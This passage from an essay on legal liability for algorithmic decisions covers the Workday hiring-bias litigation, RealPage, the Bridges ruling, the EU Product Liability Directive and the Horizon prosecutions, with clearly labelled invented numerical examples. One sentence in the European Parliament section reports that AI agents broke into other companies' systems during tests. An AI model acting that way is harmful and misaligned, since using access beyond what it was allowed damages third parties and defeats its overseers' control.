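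Lin answered that the recommendation system was itself the common policy. Whether it disadvantages older applicants is the same question however much weight each employer gives its output. In her view, the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, rather than losing a particular job.

Suppose a tool recommends 50 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones. Employer A interviews only the people it recommends, so older applicants are interviewed at 0.6 times the rate of younger ones. Employer B ignores the tool and picks interviewees at random, so its ratio should be close to 1. The tool's recommendations are equally skewed at both. A and B may not need separate trials if a court only has to decide whether to order the vendor to change the tool. They almost certainly do if it has to award damages, because B's older applicants lost nothing. Lin similarly said that the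 case could deal first with liability and an order to stop, and then with damages person by person.

Her reasoning is sound for a tool that behaves alike everywhere. It is less secure if the tool's recommendations themselves vary, as Workday said they would. Lin replied that large discrimination cases often include regions or departments with no disparity, and that claimants can rely on the net effect. But net effects can mislead. Here is another invented pair of employers, whose tool treats both age groups alike:

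| | Aged 40 and over, recommended | Under 40, recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 150 of 300 |
| Employer B | 30 of 300 | 10 of 100 |
| Both together | 80 of 400 | 160 of 400 |

The pooled ratio is 0.5 only because most older people applied to B, where the tool recommends few applicants of any age. A statistician can correct for this by calculating the expected number of older applicants recommended at each employer and adding these numbers up. If age made no difference, the tool would recommend half of A's 100 older applicants and a tenth of B's 300, or 80 in all, which is the number it recommended.

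That correction doesn't help if the tool favours a group in some jobs and disfavours it in others, which is roughly what Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics data. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Treating the system as one policy may therefore let the applicants sue together but then cause them to lose, if the harm is real but concentrated in certain jobs.

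Lin's two main rulings are also in tension. Workday is an agent only if employers have delegated decisions to it, which depends on what each employer does with the scores. Employer B, for example, has delegated nothing. Yet Lin certified the collective on the basis that the weight employers give to the scores doesn't matter. She deliberately left such questions for the second stage, after the parties have exchanged evidence, when the court examines more closely whether the members' situations are similar. At the first stage she asked only whether the allegations were plausible, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar".

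### What nobody has proved

The second stage has begun. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and opposed the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, that each customer switches on and configures them, and that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

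No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone, that a particular applicant lost a job because of them, or that any employer actually delegated its decisions to Workday. Mobley's long run of rejections was enough to start a lawsuit, but it proves little by itself. If each application had an independent 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), about six in every 1,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. Workday says that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its platform in the period, so there must be many such people.

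Some of Workday's evidence is weak too. Workday says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that the software caused the rejections. But most people who join a lawsuit about rejection have been rejected everywhere, so their accounts could hardly reveal a difference between the two groups of employers.

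The company also told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability, but this does not rebut a disparate impact claim, because a tool can produce biased results without using those traits. Amsterdam left gender, nationality and age out of Smart Check and still got biased results. Other data can also reveal a trait, as an applicant's graduation year is a fairly reliable indicator of age.

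The evidence that would settle much of this is hard to obtain because it is spread along the supply chain. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data. The tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not legally control its customers' applicant data, although it hosts them. Some customers had told the applicants' lawyers to ask Workday instead. This account comes from *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, who defend employers and advise them to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay protected. According to Workday, the applicants' expert had done no analysis of age by November because the data the expert received did not include it.

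### Enforcement without the federal government

The EEOC helped start Mobley's case, but it would probably not do so today. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close their remaining disparate impact complaints, according to the Associated Press.

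An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. In March 2026, Lin even relied on the EEOC's long-standing view that the age law protects applicants. But applicants have lost the EEOC as an investigator. The agency can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, whereas a rejected applicant has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before seeing any.

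The change is smaller in practice than on paper. Even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC's best-known software case concerned a much simpler program, the spreadsheet in Lin's terms. The tutoring company iTutorGroup had set its system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle.

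Some states have tried to fill the gap. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, divides the duties between developers and deployers. Developers must use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination in a system's intended uses, and must give deployers the documentation they need to assess it. Deployers must also use reasonable care, assess the system's impact and let people appeal decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a Coloradan in Mobley's position could not sue under it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026. HR Dive still gave the June date in March 2026, when employers were waiting to see what would happen to the law.

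### A police force that had not checked

British law puts a much heavier duty on public bodies that buy software. South Wales Police scanned crowds with live face recognition made by the Japanese company NEC. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice, challenged this in court. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him, partly because the force had breached the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes.

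The force broke the law because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though nobody had shown that it was. NEC would not reveal details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the supplier's secrecy did not excuse the force from a duty it could not delegate. They were also not persuaded by the argument that an officer checked every match, since people make mistakes too.

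The force had offered figures on wrong matches, broken down by race and sex. But the software deleted the faces of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew how many people of each group had walked past, and the force could not calculate a false positive rate for each group. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory ran the missing test on volunteers. It found no statistically significant differences between groups at the threshold the police then used, though at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

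Under the Bridges ruling, a police force that avoids testing its software breaches a legal duty even if the software is fair. An American employer may reasonably fear that a bad test result will help someone sue. The British rule is better at getting systems tested, and it puts indirect pressure on suppliers, because a vendor that refuses to answer questions may lose its public customers. But the rule binds public bodies, not private employers, and a force that checks carefully has met this particular duty even if it still causes harm.

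### Landlords who share a supplier

In the RealPage cases, the harm arises because the supplier's customers compete with one another. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private data about their current leases and that its software used those data to recommend rents to all of them. A landlord using the software alone, with only its own records, would not have caused this harm.

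American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors. Landlords who never spoke to one another may still have an agreement if each gives confidential information to the same company and knows that the others do too. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let renters pursue such a claim. Courts treat ordinary price-fixing cartels as automatically illegal, but he declined to treat this arrangement that way, so the renters would have to prove that it harmed competition.

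Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case against several hotels that had used the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that buying the same software was not by itself an unlawful restraint of trade. The guests did not claim on appeal that the hotels had pooled confidential data.

The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, announced in November 2025, takes the same approach. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents and to train its models on private data only if it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that held back price cuts. Because these terms deal with what landlords share, they wouldn't apply to petrol stations whose separate programs learn, without sharing anything, that price cuts are unprofitable.

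### Who should pay?

The usual economic argument, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For a screening tool with 200 customers, that is often the provider. In an invented example, a thorough bias test costs $50,000. The provider can run it once, but if each of the 200 employers ran it, they would spend $10 million in total. The provider can also fix a fault for every customer, which most employers can't do even for themselves.

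A test on the provider's premises won't reveal that one employer set its cut-off too high or added text about company culture that changed the scores. The employer could find that out by comparing its own interview rates, perhaps for $2,000. The provider would need records from 200 companies, and it may have promised not to look at them. Employers would have little reason to run this check if the law made only providers pay for harm, but if only employers had to pay, a provider that knew of a fault could keep quiet and go on selling.

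The ability to foresee harm is divided in roughly the same way. A provider can predict the mistakes recruiters commonly make, while the employer knows how many people it is about to interview and for which jobs. Neither can easily foresee harm that arises between customers. A company like RealPage is an exception because it decides what its customers share, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for such harm.

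Insurance provides only a mixed case for holding the provider responsible. A large vendor can spread the cost of claims across its customers through higher prices, while a small employer may not survive one lawsuit. But insurers rely on losses being independent. One fault in a widely used model could lead to claims from hundreds of employers in the same year, whereas employers' own mistakes in setting cut-offs would not all come to light at once.

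Companies can shift the cost of a claim by contract, regardless of who is legally liable. Lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, in its *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, advise employers to review what vendors promise about their tools, who will pay for a claim and whether the employer may audit. This works for a buyer with bargaining power. A firm with 30 employees will probably sign whatever the vendor sends, and the job applicant isn't a party to the contract.

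It seems best to let the injured person claim against either company and leave the two to divide the damages according to who could have prevented the harm. The applicant then doesn't have to work out whether the model or the cut-off was at fault before seeing any documents. Providers would be responsible for faults that recur across customers and for what they failed to disclose, and deployers for their own thresholds, staffing and monitoring. A recruiter or caseworker should be responsible only for what she had the information, time and authority to change.

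Vendors can fairly object that they may have to pay for harm done by customers they can't supervise, and that small vendors may leave the market. Lin's spreadsheet test limits this risk, since a supplier that only carries out an employer's own criteria isn't its agent. Employers may also find the software too much trouble and go back to sorting CVs by hand. That would not necessarily help older or Black applicants, who would have even fewer records to use in court.

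## How can harm be proved when behaviour depends on the setting?

A claimant who has the right to sue a vendor or an employer must normally still prove that the defendant was at fault or that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused it. All of this is harder when a system's results depend on where and when someone used it. If she repeats the test that went wrong, the defendant can respond to another bad result by saying that conditions were different on the day, or to a good result by saying that there was never a fault. The damage may also be hard to determine, because someone ranked too low to be interviewed has lost a chance of a job rather than a salary.

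Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. In an invented example, a fault in a lender's system raises the refusal rate among self-employed applicants from 20 to 30 per cent. If the fault never helped anyone, the lender would have refused 20 of every 30 rejected applicants anyway, so the chance that the fault caused a particular refusal is one in three. English and American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on these figures all 30 would lose, even though the fault caused ten of the refusals. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the fault more than doubled the refusal rate. Otherwise, a claimant needs the records of her own case.

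### Reconstructing one refused loan

A self-employed designer asks a bank for a €15,000 loan. A language model, which the bank rents from an AI company, reads her bank statements and classifies her income. A credit agency supplies a list of her debts. The bank's scoring model combines the income classification and the debts into a score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 600 unless a loan officer intervenes. The designer scores 555, and the officer confirms the refusal.

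There were two errors. The language model mistook her irregular client payments for missed salary, which cost her 25 points, and the agency still listed a debt she had repaid, which cost her 30. Her score should have been 610. To find this out, someone would need most of the following records:

| Record | What it would settle | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Application and bank statements | Whether the system had the right facts | Applicant and bank |
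| Her credit file on that day | Whether it still listed the old debt | Credit agency |
| Version and settings of the language model | Whether anyone can rerun the classification | AI company; the bank may know only the product's name |
| Instructions to the language model | Whether the bank told it how to treat irregular income | Bank or a software vendor |
| The language model's output | How it classified her income | Bank, if it saved the output |
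| Version of the scoring model | How many points each error cost | Bank |
| Threshold in force that day | Whether the correct score would have passed | Bank |
| What the loan officer saw, wrote and did | Whether she considered an exception | Bank |

With these records, an expert can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time. Correcting the income alone gives a score of 580, and correcting the debt alone gives 585, so the bank would still have refused the designer either way. The AI company and the credit agency can each truthfully say that its own error made no difference. Many legal systems relax the usual test of causation when two faults overlap like this, but she can't ask for that until someone has found both errors. And if the bank had raised its threshold to 620 that week, it would have refused her even with a correct score.

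The bank needs to have saved the language model's output because a rerun may not reproduce it. If 100 reruns misread the designer's income 30 times, that is good evidence that the model makes this mistake, but weak evidence that it did so in the original run. Once the AI company withdraws that version of the model, nobody can rerun it. The loan officer might also have refused the designer at 610, and the bank's decisions on other applicants just above 600 would help show how likely that was.

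### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries have to bring it into their national law by 9 December 2026.

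The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software people use over the internet, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including parts of the setting such as the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products likely to be used with it, and the effect of anything it learns after sale. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and a manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing warnings. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable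 for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if software or a missing safety update still within their control caused it.

Suppose a hospital buys a new sepsis alarm and, after too many false alarms, sets the threshold so high that it rarely sounds. The alarm misses an infection, and a patient loses a foot. The missed case doesn't prove a defect by itself, since even Epic's tuned model missed many cases. But courts must consider that a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The manufacturer could also probably have foreseen how hospitals would react to constant false alarms. If a defect and the hospital's mistake both contributed, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation.

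The directive also makes evidence easier to get. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data. Courts can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential during the case.

The claimant still carries the burden of proof, but several presumptions lighten it. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that cannot keep legally required logs counts as breaking such rules. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such defects, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

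A further presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning can be a source of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The preamble contrasts "likely" with the high degree of probability that national laws often demand, but gives no percentage. A one-in-three chance, as in the lending example, would probably not be enough. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

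The disclosure rules work less well when someone other than the defendant holds the important records. In the sepsis case, the hospital has the threshold settings and the alarm history, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The presumption about logs helps the patient if the alarm could not keep them, but not if the hospital deleted them. A patient generally has three years to sue after she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the AI Act only requires the hospital to keep the logs for six months, so unless another law requires longer, the hospital may have deleted them before she sees a lawyer.

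### Discrimination and financial loss

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless people use it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. According to the preamble, discrimination, privacy infringements and *pure economic loss* (losing money without injury or damage to property) do not trigger liability by themselves.

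This excludes most of the people in the earlier cases. The designer can't use the directive to claim for her lost loan, nor can a job applicant use it to claim for being ranked too low by a hiring tool, or a driver for paying too much for petrol. They have to rely on other laws. EU equality law gives some help, because the defendant has to disprove discrimination once the claimant shows facts that suggest it, but the claimant still has to find those facts.

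The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

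Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people don't call it innovative but hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had made a similar argument about autonomous AI agents at a summit the week before. The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly. A guest on Jahangir's programme listed Axel Voss, a German centre-right member,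 among those who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no claim to compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison with an exploding charger also has a weakness, because the new directive already covers AI products that injure people. The larger gap is for harms that chargers don't cause, such as unfair refusals. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. The debate followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. Those companies would have to use other laws, because only natural persons can claim under the directive.

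### What is an outside audit worth in court?

A claimant who can't get the defendant's records may turn to an audit by outsiders. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines how French civil courts might treat such evidence. It distinguishes two kinds of audit. A "Bobby" audit, named after the police constable on patrol, checks whether a precise rule is followed. If a travel site says it lists flights by price, one expensive flight above a cheaper one shows that it broke the rule. A "Sherlock" audit investigates a vaguer question, such as what determines the order, by sending many queries and building a replica of the algorithm from the answers.

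Bobby audits provide stronger evidence because anyone can inspect the result and often reproduce it by hand. With a Sherlock audit, the defendant can always argue that the replica differs from the original. Le Merrer and colleagues expected Sherlock audits to be more useful for alerting the public than for winning cases, although courts had not yet settled how much weight to give them.

Bobby audits have their own weaknesses. A lender with no violations in 300 test applications could still be breaking the rule for about 1 per cent of applicants, or 2,000 of its 200,000 a year. Testing a rule about rates, such as equal approval rates for men and women, also requires a representative sample. The lender can object that the test applicants had unusually short credit histories, or that it has changed its approval threshold since the test. Even a perfect sample would only show how the lender treats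 a group, so the designer would still have to show what happened to her.

How the auditors obtained their evidence can also matter. Many sites forbid automated access in their terms, as YouTube does with some exceptions, and using real people's CVs or medical records may break data protection law. According to Le Merrer and colleagues, a French judge may still accept improperly obtained evidence if obtaining it that way was necessary to support the claim and proportionate to what was at stake. The judge may reject it if a less intrusive audit would have found the same thing. Using invented applicants reduces the privacy problem, but a lender can then more easily say that they don't resemble its customers.

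An audit may therefore be most useful early in a case. Evidence that a lender often misreads irregular income could help persuade a judge that the designer's claim is plausible enough to justify disclosure, though it would not prove that the lender misread her income.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, when its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, which was not working properly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions in the previous 11 years at 90, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The increase from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50 should have raised suspicion, but each court was trying only one person. Parliament quashed the convictions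 in May 2024.

Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before that, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this changed because prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament then repealed the section. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the current presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

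A subpostmaster could hardly rebut the presumption that the system was reliable, since she could see only her own branch's accounts. The presumption also treats reliability as a fixed property of the whole system, but software that produces correct accounts in most branches on most days can still be wrong in one branch on one evening. The court needed to know whether the accounts were correct in that branch on that evening.

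The government began reviewing the presumption in January 2025, but according to Mayer Brown, the government's proposals would keep it. DIGIT reports that the government blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, since a prosecutor willing to hide known bugs might also have sworn that there were none. But under the old rule, the Post Office would have had to produce some evidence that Horizon worked before a subpostmaster had to produce any evidence that it was faulty.

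Restoring the old rule for every computer would also be impractical, because text messages and breathalyser readings come from computers too. Probable Futures, a British research project, proposes three levels of scrutiny. Complex probabilistic systems would get the most scrutiny, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules would get the least. The prosecution would carry the burden of proof. This seems better than a single rule for all machines, though a simple accounting program can do great harm, as Horizon did.

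In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. The campaign group JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment and warned in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes make reform more urgent. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the debate, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). When peers discussed the subject again on 10 March, those who had met the minister expected changes to the rules of criminal procedure that would leave the presumption in place. The peer Beeban Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would get access to the system behind the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill has since become law as the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

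The same argument continues over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that branches ran from floppy disks. The government has agreed to compensate people affected by it, but in March the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### Design records or explanations?

Disclosure rules still do not settle what organisations should have to record and tell people. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the law should focus on how organisations designed and tested a system rather than demand an explanation of each output. In his view, no system is wholly inscrutable, because someone chose it for a purpose and had reasons to think it would work. Investigators can ask the organisation who set the requirements, which alternatives were rejected and how it knows the system works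 as intended. They can also measure the system's results in use.

Kroll gives several reasons to distrust individual explanations. A computer can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people tend to believe it. An explanation may also describe the calculation accurately without showing whether the calculation makes sense. For example, a lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Telling a refused applicant that her clothes lowered her score would be truthful, but a proper review would have rejected the model before anyone used it. An explanation of one applicant's result also can't reveal that a lender treats a whole group worse.

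He also insists that developers can make any system's results reproducible, even if it uses randomness, and calls it malpractice not to when a system should be reproducible. That is a fair demand of whoever runs the model. But a bank that rents a language model can't stop the AI company from withdrawing the version it used, even if the bank saves its inputs and outputs.

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues for explanations on the grounds that people who can't understand a decision can't meaningfully contest it or obtain redress, and that complaints from those affected act as "fire alarms" that reveal faults to everyone else. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* adds that explanation is often feasible, since many systems use fairly simple models such as decision trees, and there are promising methods for more complex ones.

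Kroll is right that design records matter more for proving a pattern, but they are weaker evidence of what happened on a particular day. Amsterdam documented Smart Check thoroughly, and the pilot still went differently from the tests. Design records also don't help someone who doesn't know she has a reason to ask for them, and courts often require some sign of a fault before they order disclosure. If the bank tells the designer that an unpaid debt lowered her score, she can use a receipt to prove that she had repaid it. But she would need the test records to find out whether the bank had ever tested its language model on people without a salary.
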